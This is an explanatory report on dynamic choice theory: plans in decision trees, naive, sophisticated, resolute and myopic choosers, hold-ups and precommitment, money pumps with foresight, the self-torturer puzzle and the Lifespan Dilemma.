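# Dynamic consistency and precommitment in multi-stage decisions when utilities change

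## Plans, decision trees and four ways of choosing

Dynamic choice theory is the branch of decision theory that deals with decisions made in stages, where an agent's early choices affect its later options. Its central problem is that an agent may consider everything it might have to decide, settle on the best plan, start to carry it out, and partway through prefer to do something else. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, opened the modern discussion with a consumer who plans his spending over future years and then departs from the plan, even though his desires and means have turned out just as he expected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a wider family of cases, in which a series of choices serves a person's concerns badly even though each choice seems to serve them well on its own.

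### Trees, plans and prospects

A decision tree is a diagram of a staged decision, usually drawn from left to right. Squares mark choice nodes, where the agent must choose. Circles mark chance nodes, where something outside the agent's control determines what happens next. Every path ends in a final outcome. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that includes everything the agent cares about. If she cares about having kept her word, for instance, the outcome includes whether she kept it.

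Suppose a walker must decide tonight whether to book an early train to the hills. If she goes, the weather will be clear with probability 0.7 and stormy with probability 0.3. Once she sees the weather, she can climb or stay in the valley. Her tree has a choice node tonight, a chance node for the weather, and another choice node after each weather outcome.

Utilities are numbers that represent her preferences, with higher numbers for outcomes she prefers more. Suppose a day at home has utility 4. Climbing has utility 10 in clear weather and 0 in a storm, while the valley has 5 in clear weather and 3 in a storm.

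A plan specifies what to choose at every choice node the agent may reach. The walker has five plans. She can stay at home, or she can take the train and combine either action in clear weather with either action in a storm. Each plan offers a prospect, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The plan "go, climb if it is clear, keep to the valley if it storms" offers a 0.7 chance of the outcome worth 10 and a 0.3 chance of the outcome worth 3. Its expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, which is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.9. Climbing whatever the weather has an expected utility of 7, keeping to the valley whatever the weather has 4.4, and climbing only in a storm has 3.5. Staying at home is worth 4 for certain. According to expected utility theory, she should prefer the plan worth 7.9. In a tree without chance nodes, each plan follows a single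 path to one certain outcome.

### Choosing a plan once and choosing again at each node

The walker could pick her plan tonight and have a guide hold her to it. More realistically, she decides only about the train tonight and about the climb when she gets there. She can then use backward induction, which means solving the tree from its last choices to its first. In clear weather she would climb, for 10 rather than 5. In a storm she would keep to the valley, for 3 rather than 0. Taking the train is therefore worth 7.9 to her, more than the 4 she would get by not taking it, so she books.

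The two procedures agree here because the expected utility of a plan is a sum with one term for each kind of weather. Her action in a storm adds 0.3 times its utility to that sum and doesn't affect the other term, so the action that is best when the storm arrives is also the best one to include in the plan. This result depends on her ranking prospects by expected utility and keeping the same utilities throughout. If either condition fails, the plan she would choose at the start may differ from the choices she would make one at a time.

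Dynamic consistency requires that if a plan may be chosen at the start, the rest of it may still be chosen at every later node it leads to. Schwarz, in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, a post about causal decision theory, gives this as the most popular formulation and is unsure why it gets so much attention. He calls a plan choosable if it would be a rational pick from a menu of whole plans, and implementable if at each node the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes there. He asks why anyone should expect the agent's attitude to a plan to stay the same along the way if it would be irrational to carry out the plan anyway. The complaint has some force, and it anticipates the reasoning of an agent who drops a plan from consideration because he would never complete it.

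Lotito points out in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* that some of the economist Peter Hammond's later papers use a much weaker notion of consistency, which requires only that an agent's choices carry out some plan. Any series of choices meets this requirement. Even someone who swore to stop after one drink and had six has carried out the plan of having six. The stricter requirement can be violated because it compares what the agent does with the plan it actually adopted.

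Separability is a different principle, and it is central to most disputes about broken plans. Under separability, what is rational at a node depends only on what the agent can still reach from there, not on the branches not taken or the plan made at the beginning. Earlier choices can still matter by changing the agent's wealth, information or tastes, but those effects show up in the part of the tree that lies ahead. Gustafsson calls the principle Decision-Tree Separability. The economist Mark Machina calls what appears to be the same idea "consequentialism", and Busemeyer, Weg and colleagues (2000), in *Dynamic and Consequential Consistency of Choices Between Paths of Decision Trees*, write of "consequential consistency", which they distinguish from following a plan through to the end.

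Dynamic consistency compares how the agent evaluates a plan at the start with how they evaluate the rest of it later. Separability compares the agent's choice partway through a plan with the choice they would make if they faced the same decision with no history.

### Three reasons for leaving a plan

People leave plans for reasons that have little in common, and only some of those reasons raise a problem.

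If the walker arrives in a storm and stays in the valley, she is following her plan, which allowed for storms. A friend might accuse her of changing her mind, because she had mentioned only the more likely part of the plan, "I'm going climbing tomorrow." Definitions of dynamic consistency therefore make an exception for new information. Lotito, for example, restricts the requirement to cases without new information or involuntary error. Information that the agent could foresee as possible belongs in the tree as a chance node, and a proper plan already contains a response to it.

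Real plans are never that complete. If the walker finds the valley closed by a landslide she had never considered, her plan doesn't cover it and she must make a new one. This isn't inconsistent either. A commenter on Schwarz's post stated the proviso as a requirement that the agent learn nothing unexpected during the sequence, and Schwarz welcomed this formulation. The agent expects to learn that she has taken the first step of her own plan, so learning it doesn't excuse a change of plan.

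Her utilities may also change. Suppose the weather is clear, as she had hoped, but at the foot of the hill she no longer wants to climb, even though she has learned nothing about the hill. The plan was best by the utilities she had when she made it, but not by her present ones. Some changes in utilities come with the passage of time whatever the agent does, while others result from the agent's earlier choices. Strotz studied the first kind in an analysis of how people discount the future. Hammond set the distinction aside because in both cases the problem arises from a preference between two options reversing between planning and acting.

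Or her options may change. At the station an acquaintance offers her a seat in a car going to the coast, and she would rather see the coast than climb. Her tastes and the forecast haven't changed, but the tree she drew last night didn't include this option. If she had thought such an offer possible, she could have included it behind a chance node and planned for it. If not, she draws a new tree, and accepting the lift violates no requirement of consistency. She may still lose money, because she has paid for a train ticket that she wouldn't have bought had she known about the car. The value of buying the ticket depended on a later offer that she hadn't considered.

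### The potential addict

Hammond published the standard example of changed utilities in 1976. In Lotito's retelling, a man is considering whether to take an addictive drug. He would most like to take it while it is harmless and then stop, but he would rather never take it than become an addict. He is certain that he will become addicted if he starts, and part of being addicted is preferring to continue.

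The tree has two choice nodes and no chance nodes. At the first node he either tries the drug or abstains, and abstaining ends the problem. If he tries it, he reaches a second node, where he either stops or continues. The example needs only rankings, but numbers make it easier to follow.

| Outcome | Utility before trying | Utility after trying |
|---|---|---|
| Try and stop | 7 | 4 |
| Abstain | 5 | out of reach |
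| Try and continue | 0 | 6 |

The example only requires comparing numbers within each column. The 7 and the 5 explain why trying looks attractive at the outset, and the 6 and the 4 explain why he would go on. It is doubtful what comparing numbers across columns, such as the 7 and the 6, would mean.

The man learns nothing new between the two nodes, since he knew from the start what the drug would do to him, and no one offers him anything. Only his utilities change. At the first node, "try and stop" is the best plan, with a utility of 7 against 5 and 0 for the other two. But by his utilities at the second node, stopping is worse than continuing, so he then prefers to abandon the plan.

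### Naive, sophisticated, resolute and myopic choice

A naive chooser picks the plan that now looks best without asking whether he will later depart from it. He compares utilities of 7, 5 and 0, adopts "try and stop", which has 7, and takes the drug. At the second node he again picks what looks best, and he continues because continuing is now worth 6 and stopping 4. By his original utilities, this outcome is worth 0, the worst in the tree. A chooser who understands his own psychology is still naive if he leaves it out of the calculation.

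The sophisticated chooser predicts his later choices and picks the best of the plans he would carry out. Strotz called this "consistent planning", and Hammond gave it its present name. It is backward induction, except that the prediction and the evaluation use different utilities. The chooser predicts his choice at the second node from the utilities he will have there, and finds that he will continue. He then evaluates trying and continuing by his present utilities, which make it worth 0. "Try and stop" is ruled out because he would not carry it out. He therefore abstains, since abstaining is worth 5.

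He has avoided the disaster, but he gets 2 less than he could have if his own future preferences didn't stand in the way. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out because he adopted it, with no outside force to hold him. He tries the drug and stops at the second node, although continuing is better by his utilities at that moment. This gives him 7 by his first utilities. In *Resolute Choice in interaction*, Lotito says that later evaluation constrains the sophisticated chooser's plan, whereas the resolute chooser's plan constrains his later choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave resolute choice its fullest defence, but others deny that choosing this way is rational, or even possible.

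Suppose a second man starts at the second node with the same utilities, 6 for continuing and 4 for stopping, but has made no plan. He continues, and so gets what he now wants. Separability requires the resolute chooser to continue too, because his remaining options are identical. He stops instead, so he gets his 7 by violating separability. The naive chooser respects separability at the second node but violates dynamic consistency. The sophisticated chooser satisfies both principles, but choosing node by node gets him 5, whereas a single binding choice among whole plans would have got him 7. Given these utilities, no way of choosing node by node satisfies both principles and also gets the 7.

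The scores of 0, 5 and 7 all use the man's utilities before he tries the drug. By his later utilities, the naive chooser does better than the resolute one, with 6 against 4. Writers discussing the example usually judge the outcomes by the earlier utilities, but that choice needs a defence.

Resolute choice also differs from precommitment, which is acting now to remove a later option or attach a penalty to it. The literature sometimes blurs the two. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, illustrate resoluteness with Ulysses, who had his crew bind him to the mast so that he could not steer for the Sirens. They illustrate sophistication with a Ulysses who sails home by another route. They mean the binding metaphorically. If the ropes are taken literally, they are precommitment, and the decision tree needs an extra branch at the start to include them. The potential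 addict's tree has no such branch, so if he stops, he does so only by deciding to.

The fourth way of choosing is myopic choice, or one-shot evaluation, in which the agent judges each choice as if it were the only one she will ever make. In the drug example, myopic and naive choosers act alike. A first dose judged by itself is much the same as trying the drug and stopping, so the myopic chooser also tries it, and then continues. In the walker's tree, they act differently. With no later choices, a train ticket would get the walker only an early start and a platform in the hills, which is worth less than a day at home, so a myopic walker stays in bed and gets 4. Naive, sophisticated and resolute walkers all take the train and get 7.9. They all do the same things when they arrive, because with constant utilities they will want to complete the best plan. Myopic choice therefore does damage even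 when nothing about the agent changes, whereas naive choice is harmless unless the agent's later preferences diverge from the plan.

Older writing often uses "myopic" for what this report calls naive choice. Lotito's review treats the two words as synonyms, as do Hey and Lotito (2007) in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, where the man who tries the drug intending to stop is "myopic (naïve)". Two years later, Hey and Panaccione distinguished the two. Their subjects divided a sum of money between two options, one of which was then selected at random, and made a second division of the money they had placed on that option. A naive subject considers the final payments when making the first division but overlooks that he may want to divide differently at the second. A myopic subject makes the first division as though it settled what he would be paid. Gustafsson makes the same distinction, and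 this report uses "myopic" only in this narrower sense from here on.

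## How a later offer changes what the first deal is worth

The walker who had already bought her train ticket lost money because she had never considered that someone might offer her a lift. An agent can also lose money to later offers that she could have foreseen, even if her tastes never change. Two small deals show how. All amounts are utilities, so the agent ranks plans by their expected totals.

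### A good payment in a bad deal

A buyer can pay 10 for a machine worth 15 to her. Once she has paid, the seller demands another 8 for a part that only he supplies, and without the part the machine is worthless. At the first choice node, she either buys the machine or walks away with 0. At the second, she either pays the 8 and ends up with 15 − 10 − 8 = −3, or refuses and ends up with −10.

A myopic buyer sees a gain of 5 at the first node, where she expects to get a machine worth 15 for 10. At the second node she sees a gain of 7, because paying another 8 will get her the same machine. She accepts both times and ends up 3 worse off than if she had declined the first deal. The two gains don't add up to 12 because each includes the value of the machine, and she gets only one.

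The buyer's mistake is making the first deal, not paying the 8 demanded later. Once she has paid the first 10, she can't get it back, so she loses 3 if she pays the 8 and 10 if she refuses because the machine would cost her 18 in total. By backward induction, she can predict at the start that she would pay the second demand. Buying is therefore worth −3 and walking away is worth 0, so she should walk away before paying anything.

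Economists call this kind of second demand a hold-up. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, describe a man who installs a printing press for a publisher. The press costs him $4,000 a day in capital and $1,500 a day to run, and the publisher has agreed to pay $5,500, so he breaks even. A second publisher nearby would pay $3,500. Once the press is in place, the first publisher can cut his payment to just over $3,500, and the owner does best to accept, although he loses nearly $2,000 a day. If there were no second publisher, the owner would accept anything above $2,500, which covers his running costs and the $1,000 a day he could get by moving the press elsewhere. The owner can also make threats, and a newspaper that can't quickly find another press may have to pay more if he claims that the machine keeps breaking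 down.

People who foresee hold-ups protect themselves at a cost. Klein and colleagues expect them to invest less in specialised equipment and to keep standby facilities that would otherwise be a waste of money. Similarly, the buyer who walks away avoids losing 3 but misses the gain of 5 she could have had from a seller who stopped at 10.

### A losing first step that is worth taking

Suppose a firm offers her a trial that costs 3 and returns nothing on its own. If she takes it, there is a 50% chance that the firm will offer her a follow-up deal with a net value of 10, and otherwise she gets nothing more. A myopic chooser considers only the loss of 3 and declines. Backward induction starts with the follow-up, which she would accept because 10 is more than 0. The trial is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2, and she should take it. At this price, any chance of a follow-up above 30% would justify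 the trial.

Naive choice does no harm in either example, just as it did none to the walker, provided that the chooser knows the whole tree.

Companies face the same choice when they enter a market in stages. In his textbook chapter *The Options to Expand and to Abandon*, Aswath Damodaran imagines the Brazilian drinks company Ambev launching its soft drink Guarana in large American cities. The launch would cost $500 million and bring in an expected $400 million. Expanding to the rest of the country would cost $1 billion and, on present estimates, bring in only $750 million. Both stages look like losses, but Ambev would pay for the expansion only if its prospects improved enough within five years. Damodaran uses an option-pricing model to value the option to expand at $203 million, which turns the first stage's $100 million loss into a gain of $103 million.

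The figure depends on how uncertain the market is and how long the firm can wait, and Damodaran admits that the five-year limit is arbitrary. He also warns that managers have long cited strategic opportunities to justify overpaying for acquisitions. One of his tests is whether the first investment is a prerequisite for the second. If the firm were just as likely to offer the follow-up to people who skipped the trial, skipping it would be worth 5 and taking it only 2.

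### Promising to refuse

Before she pays the 10, the buyer of the machine might try to rescue her deal by promising herself that she will refuse any further demand. The promise affects her result as follows.

| | Seller demands 8 more | Seller demands nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer would pay | −3 | 5 |
| Buyer would refuse | −10 | 5 |

Being ready to refuse can help her only by changing what the seller does, since it never makes her better off within either column. If he never hears of the promise, or makes the demand anyway, she must either break her word and lose 3 or keep it and lose 10. If he hears of the promise and believes it, he knows that a demand will bring him nothing, so even a little trouble or harm to his reputation gives him a reason not to make one.

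Buying can be worthwhile even if he might still make the demand, but her promise has to make that much less likely. Suppose he still makes the demand with probability *q* and she really would refuse. Buying is then worth 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q*, which is positive only if *q* is below one third.

The seller also has a reason to doubt her, because he can see that when the time comes she will prefer paying 8 to losing something worth 15. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes a solution to a similar problem. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay no more than $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so his refusal is sincere. A forfeit of more than 7 would make the machine buyer's refusal sincere too, since she gains 7 by giving in at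 the second node.

Schelling says the other side must see and understand such a commitment, and calls it "a needless surrender of flexibility" otherwise. Even a visible commitment can fail. If the buyer and seller both commit by letter and the letters cross, each may be tied to a price the other can't accept. The seller may also pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

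A contract that fixes the whole price before she pays would address the problem more directly. Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, gives the example of General Motors and Fisher Body. Before Fisher invested in the capacity to make closed car bodies, General Motors agreed to buy all of its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. By tying itself to one supplier, General Motors gave up its power to hold Fisher up. The Economics Network, which supports economics teaching, notes that the history of this case is sharply disputed. It also describes a classroom hold-up game in which backward induction predicts the players' choices well.

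Peter Klein's blog post *That Great Klein (1996) Paper* (2009) summarises Benjamin Klein's explanation of why hold-ups catch even far-sighted people. They knowingly leave gaps in their contracts because filling them would cost more than it is worth. Someone who loses because of such a gap may still have made a good decision at the start.

### The dean's three contracts

In the deals so far, the agent has sensible preferences and goes wrong only by ignoring what comes next. Gustafsson opens *Money-Pump Arguments* with a case in which the preferences themselves are in question. A new professor is offered a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, because the pay is so much better. She would rather be an associate professor at $5,500 than an assistant professor, because the post carries more prestige for slightly less money. She prefers the full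 professorship to the associate one for the same reason, so her preferences form a cycle.

The dean, who knows this, charges her $20 to swap the full professorship for the assistant post. He charges another $20 to swap that for the associate post, and a third $20 to return the full professorship. She judges each swap as if it were the last and prefers what she gets to what she gives up, even after paying. She ends with the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

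Even a careful person can have cyclic preferences. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz borrows an example in which a person compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. He can't tell very similar shades apart. The second box has a better blue ball than the first, the third has a better green ball than the second, and the first has a better red ball than the third. He sees no other differences when he compares each pair. If he prefers a box that is visibly better in one colour and no worse in the others, his preferences form a cycle.

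Naive choice doesn't reliably protect the professor. When she compares whole plans, every result is worse than some other, so none is best. Gustafsson considers a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some rival beats both that option and everything that option beats. The rule excludes paying $60 for the full professorship, but it allows her to plan to stop at the associate post. Once she gets there, she can no longer keep the full professorship for free, and the same rule lets her buy it back.

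Foresight stops this version of the pump. Suppose the professor knows that the dean will make exactly three offers and that a refusal ends the offers. At the third offer she would pay to get the full professorship back. Accepting the second would therefore lead to the full professorship at a total cost of $60, while refusing it would leave her with the assistant post at a cost of $20. She prefers the latter, so she would refuse. At the first offer she is in effect choosing between the full professorship for nothing and the assistant post for $20. She takes the assistant post, so she pays only once and gets something she prefers to what she had.

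### A dean who keeps asking

The professor escapes because she can end the trading by saying no. Rabinowicz, who had argued that foresight was enough protection, found in 1997 that a persistent trader removes this escape by repeating each refused offer at the next stage.

Suppose the dean has three stages in which to make offers. At the last stage, the professor will accept whatever swap is offered, because she prefers each contract to the one before it and no more offers will follow. At the second stage she knows this, so accepting would leave her one swap further around the circle than refusing. She always prefers to be one swap further on, so she accepts there too. At the first stage, refusing would lead to two swaps and the associate post at a cost of $40, while accepting would lead to three swaps and the full professorship at a cost of $60. She prefers the full professorship even at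 the extra $20, so she accepts every offer and knowingly loses $60. Rabinowicz proves that the result holds for any number of stages, provided that the payments never reverse her preferences.

Critics of backward induction object to the argument's assumption about what she would do after refusing the first offer. If backward induction is the rational way to choose, she could reach that position only by choosing irrationally. She would then have evidence that she doesn't always choose rationally, so it is unclear why she should still expect to accept the next two offers.

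Gustafsson shows that the pump depends on this expectation. Suppose the professor predicts that if she accepted the first offer, she would irrationally refuse the other two and be left with the assistant post. She also predicts that if she refused the first offer, she would accept the other two and finish with the associate post. She prefers the associate post, so she should refuse the first offer, and the pump fails. Her prediction is consistent because she expects irrational choices only after a first step that was itself irrational. Rabinowicz replies that in a short series, an agent firmly confident in her own reasoning could dismiss one lapse as an isolated mistake. Perhaps she could, but it is harder to show that rationality requires her to do so.

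### Paying at the start

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the difficulty by reversing the order of the offers and stipulating that accepting any offer ends the series. They call the result the Upfront Money Pump. The dean first invites the professor to pay $20 to keep her full professorship and receive no further offers. If she declines, he offers to swap it for the associate post for free. If she declines again, he offers to swap it for the assistant post, also for free. If she declines all three offers, she keeps the full professorship without paying.

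| Offer | If she accepts | What she expects if she refuses | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Full professorship, less $20 | Associate post | Accept |
| Second | Associate post | Assistant post | Accept |
| Third | Assistant post | Full professorship | Accept |

Backward induction starts from the bottom row. She would accept the third offer, so refusing the second would leave her with the assistant post. She would therefore accept the second, so refusing the first would leave her with the associate post. She prefers the full professorship to the associate post even at a cost of $20, so she accepts the first offer and pays, although she could have kept the professorship without paying by refusing all three offers.

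Every choice that backward induction prescribes here ends the series. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call such problems "BI-terminating" and can defend the result without assuming anything about how the professor would behave after an irrational choice. They start their proof by supposing that refusing the first offer is rational.

1. The professor can then reach the second offer without having chosen irrationally, so she is still rational there and still trusts her later rationality.
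2. Suppose that refusing the second offer is rational too. She can then reach the third offer rationally, and she would accept the assistant post.
3. At the second offer she would foresee this. She prefers the associate post, so refusing is irrational after all, and she would accept.
4. At the first offer she would foresee that refusing leads to the associate post. She prefers to pay $20 and keep the full professorship, so refusing the first offer is irrational, which contradicts the starting supposition.

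The proof assumes that she is rational, and trusts that she will be rational later, only at nodes she can reach without an irrational choice. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz say that no similar proof works for the pump with repeated offers.

The loss can be large. If a difference of one cent never reverses any of her preferences, however much she has already paid, the dean can arrange enough rounds to make her first payment more than a million dollars.

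A defender of the professor might say that she did nothing wrong, because she couldn't make her later self refuse and so couldn't refuse all three offers. Gustafsson agrees that paying at the first node seems rational given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences themselves, because their circular structure prevents her from refusing all three. A resolute professor could stick to a plan of refusing, if choosing that way is rational.

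In his earlier paper, Rabinowicz accepted that foresight doesn't protect people with cyclic preferences, but he doubted that their losses prove them irrational. He argued that a preference can have good grounds and still have bad consequences, and that the comparison of the ornaments may be well grounded. He also pointed out that a trader can exploit a married couple in the same way even if neither spouse has cyclic preferences. Suppose a couple owns a boat. The wife prefers a caravan to the boat and the boat to a cabin, while the husband prefers the cabin to the caravan. If each can trade without the other's consent, she swaps the boat for the caravan, he swaps the caravan for the cabin, and she swaps the cabin for the boat, paying the trader each time. They end up with the boat they started with and have lost three payments, although each of them acted rationally.

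The comparison supports his claim that a series of rational choices can add up to a sure loss, but it is less convincing as a defence of the professor. The couple lose because two people want different things, whereas she has the same preferences at every node and is solely responsible for her loss. Even so, the money pump proves her irrational only if preferences can be faulted for the losses they could lead to, and someone who judges preferences only by the reasons for them can reject that premise.

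### Offers that nobody has announced

All these arguments assume that the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance, but the professor in the dean's office learns of each new offer only after paying for the last. Her losing $60 therefore doesn't yet show that anything is wrong with her preferences. A person with ordinary preferences can also lose money to someone who knows more, for example by buying a house from a seller who has hidden the damp. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore require that the exploiter know nothing that the agent doesn't.

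The same holds for the machine. If the buyer had no reason to expect a second demand, paying 10 for something worth 15 was a good decision that turned out badly. Her decision is harder to excuse if she could have suspected that another demand was coming and included it in her decision tree.

If she thinks he will demand 8 more with probability *q*, buying is worth 5 − 8*q*, because she would pay the extra 8. She should buy if *q* is below 0.625 and walk away if it is higher. The same method works for several possible demands. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance he will demand nothing more, a 30% chance he will demand 8 and a 20% chance he will demand 14. She would pay either sum to save something worth 15, so the machine is worth 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 9.8. That is just below the price of 10, so she should decline.

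In general, she starts with what she gains or loses from the first deal by itself. Then, for each way things might continue, she adds its probability times the value of her best response. The trial is the favourable case, where she loses 3 for a 50% chance of gaining 10. The sum gets harder to work out as the number of possible offers grows, as in the puzzles of the self-torturer and the Lifespan Dilemma, where a long series of attractive offers leads to a terrible outcome.

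She should use the probabilities that hold if she accepts the first deal, because a seller can wait to see whether she has committed herself before deciding what to ask. If she estimates the chance of a second demand from deals in which buyers could easily go elsewhere, she will probably set it too low. She should consider what he could gain from a demand once she has paid, which here is up to 15. She should also revise her estimate after each trade. By the time the dean turns to the assistant contract again, the professor has seen him come back after every trade, so she can no longer reasonably assume that the next offer is the last.

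Unlike the buyer, the professor can't complete the calculation, because it needs a utility for each outcome. No numbers can make the full professorship higher than the associate post, the associate post higher than the assistant post, and the assistant post higher than the full professorship.

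## Long series of offers that each look worth taking

The professor's cycle has only three steps, so anyone who writes them down can see that something is odd. A cycle of a thousand small steps is harder to spot because each step looks sensible. Other long series look similar but cause trouble for different reasons, and in one of them it isn't clear that anything has gone wrong.

### The self-torturer

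Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagines a man who wears a device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may try out the whole dial, and then he either stays at his current setting or advances by one. Each advance earns him $10,000 and can't be reversed. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, but he can between settings that are far apart. If he advances every week, he reaches the top after about nineteen years with $10 million. By then, as White (2017) describes the case, he is in so much pain that he would return all the money to turn the device off.

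He prefers stopping at setting 1 to stopping at 0, because he is $10,000 richer and feels the same. For the same reason he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and so on up to 1,000 over 999. But he prefers 0 to 1,000. If ">" means that he prefers what stands on the left, his preferences are

0 > 1,000 > 999 > … > 2 > 1 > 0.

No utilities fit this pattern, just as none fit the professor's cycle. If he judges each week's offer by itself, he goes all the way to the top. Comparing whole plans helps him no more than it helped the professor.

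Foresight helped the professor when she knew that refusing would end the offers. It also spares the self-torturer his agony, but the result is unsatisfactory because his earnings depend on where the dial ends, which he has no reason to care about. Suppose that refusing an advance ends the series and, crudely, that he prefers the higher of two settings if they are fewer than 100 apart and otherwise prefers the lower. Working back from 1,000, he would go on from any setting above 900, because that leads to 1,000, which is fewer than 100 settings away. At 900 he would stop, because 1,000 is too far away. From the settings just below 900, going on therefore leads only to 900, so he would go on from those, and he would stop again at 800. The stopping points continue down in hundreds to 0, where he refuses the first offer because he foresees that accepting it would take him to 100. He ends with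 nothing, although he would rather have stopped at any setting from 1 to 99. If the dial had run to 1,050, the same reasoning would have taken him to 50 and earned him $500,000.

The self-torturer may be wrong to think that every step is worth the money. If the pain at setting 1,000 outweighs $10 million, the average step does more than $10,000 worth of harm, so at least one step must be a bad bargain. This argument works if the harms of the steps can be measured in money and added up. He can reply that no single step harms him, because he feels the same after it.

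Tenenbaum and Raffman's *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* discusses Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy's answer to this reply. In that answer, the self-torturer tries the settings many times in different orders and describes each one in words. He describes the two ends of the dial differently, so the frequencies of his descriptions must change between some neighbouring settings. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next 4% of the time. Arntzenius and McCarthy conclude that he should expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and that at some point the money no longer makes up for the extra pain.

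Tenenbaum and Raffman object that he may care only about how he feels now, not about which words he would use on other occasions. They also point out that the puzzle arises even if he can feel each step, since most people would accept a slight extra pain for a large sum but would refuse any sum for a life of agony.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's example of a smoker presents a harder problem. Suppose each cigarette carries the same tiny, independent chance of causing cancer and gives the same pleasure. The smoker would accept that risk for one cigarette but not the accumulated risk of a lifetime's smoking. If his preferences are stable, every choice he faces is the same as the last, so no cigarette can be the one at which smoking stops being worth the risk. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue that orthodox theory then allows him only to smoke always or never, even though smoking a few and then quitting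 seems sensible.

### Stopping somewhere acceptable

Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. Suppose he chooses setting 25. When he gets there he would prefer 26, but he stops because that was his plan.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think this requirement is too strict. If he goes on to 26 and stops there, he is richer, feels no different and is still far from serious pain, so it is hard to see what he has done wrong. Michael Bratman's defence of the plan appeals to the regret he would feel after sliding to 1,000, but Tenenbaum and Raffman ask why a rational person who passes 25 should expect to slide that far. He knows that the top of the dial is unacceptable, so he has good reason to stop before it.

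Tenenbaum and Raffman's own account starts from what they call vague projects, such as writing a book. A writer must work on many afternoons, but no particular afternoon is necessary. On many of them she would rather read the newspaper, and reading one more article would make no difference to the book. But if she read the paper whenever she preferred to, she would never finish the book. Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that her project requires her to work often enough and permits her to work on any given afternoon, even when something else looks better then. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is.

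The self-torturer has two such projects, making a good amount of money and living a life relatively free of pain. Because of the pain project, he may refuse an offer even though he would prefer to accept it. Because of the money project, he shouldn't refuse offers from the beginning. He is rational if he stops at a point that serves both projects acceptably, whether or not he chose that point beforehand.

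This account also explains why a single offer is different. Suppose Barry has chronic back pain, and researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will make it imperceptibly worse. His present pain may be as bad as the pain at which the self-torturer ought to stop, but he can surely take the money, because he isn't facing a series of offers that threatens his prospects of a bearable life. If the right choice depended only on how each of them ranks the two levels of pain with their payments, Barry and the self-torturer would have to choose the same way.

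The account doesn't tell the self-torturer in which week to stop. If he passes setting 25 because one more step makes no difference, he can give the same reason at 26. Tenenbaum and Raffman compare him to someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web and stops in time to finish it, without having decided beforehand when to stop. People do manage this, but they also miss deadlines. A planned stopping point adds little for someone who reliably stops in time. Someone who doesn't may do better to choose a setting and a date in advance, because knowing that he was permitted to stop will give him little help.

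Robert Nozick suggested another way to stop, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies to this case. After ten comfortable advances, the self-torturer might come to see the next one as standing for all the remaining advances. He would then dislike it as much as the dial's highest setting, although its actual effect would be no larger than before.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the puzzle concerns rational choice at all. In the sorites paradox, removing one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves no heap. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that if vague projects only produce cases of this paradox, they give no reason to revise the orthodox theory. "One more step won't make my life unacceptable" would then be tempting for the same reason as "one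 grain won't make the difference", and would need the same treatment. He contends that Tenenbaum and Raffman's argument fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer.

### The Lifespan Dilemma

Eliezer Yudkowsky's Lifespan Dilemma (2009), based on an argument by Wei Dai, uses exact amounts, so vagueness can't be the explanation. An agent has an 80% chance of living for 10^(10^10) years and otherwise dies within the hour. A powerful being offers to increase the lifespan he gets if he survives from N years to 10^N years, in exchange for multiplying his chance of survival by 0.999999. If he accepts, he gets another offer on the same terms.

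After *n* acceptances, his chance of a long life is 0.8 × 0.999999^*n*. To find when this reaches 1 in 10^1000, set the two equal and take natural logarithms:

*n* = (1000 × ln 10 + ln 0.8) / (−ln 0.999999) ≈ (2302.585 − 0.223) / 0.0000010000005 ≈ 2,302,361,000.

After accepting about 2.3 billion offers, he has exchanged a probable long life for almost certain death within the hour. If he survives the hour, the number of years he will live is a tower of about 2.3 billion tens, each the exponent of the ten below it.

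If death within the hour has utility 0, a deal raises his expected utility whenever 0.999999 times the utility of the longer life exceeds the utility of the shorter one. The longer life therefore needs only about a millionth more utility. Even an agent whose utility grows as slowly as the logarithm of his lifespan will accept, since the first deal raises that logarithm from 10 billion to 10^(10 billion).

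At the start, such an agent also prefers accepting all 2.3 billion deals to accepting none, and at each later node he still wants to go on. He satisfies dynamic consistency because he never departs from his plan. He isn't being tricked either, since he would accept the whole exchange in a single step. A critic can call his utilities absurd but can't accuse him of failing to look ahead.

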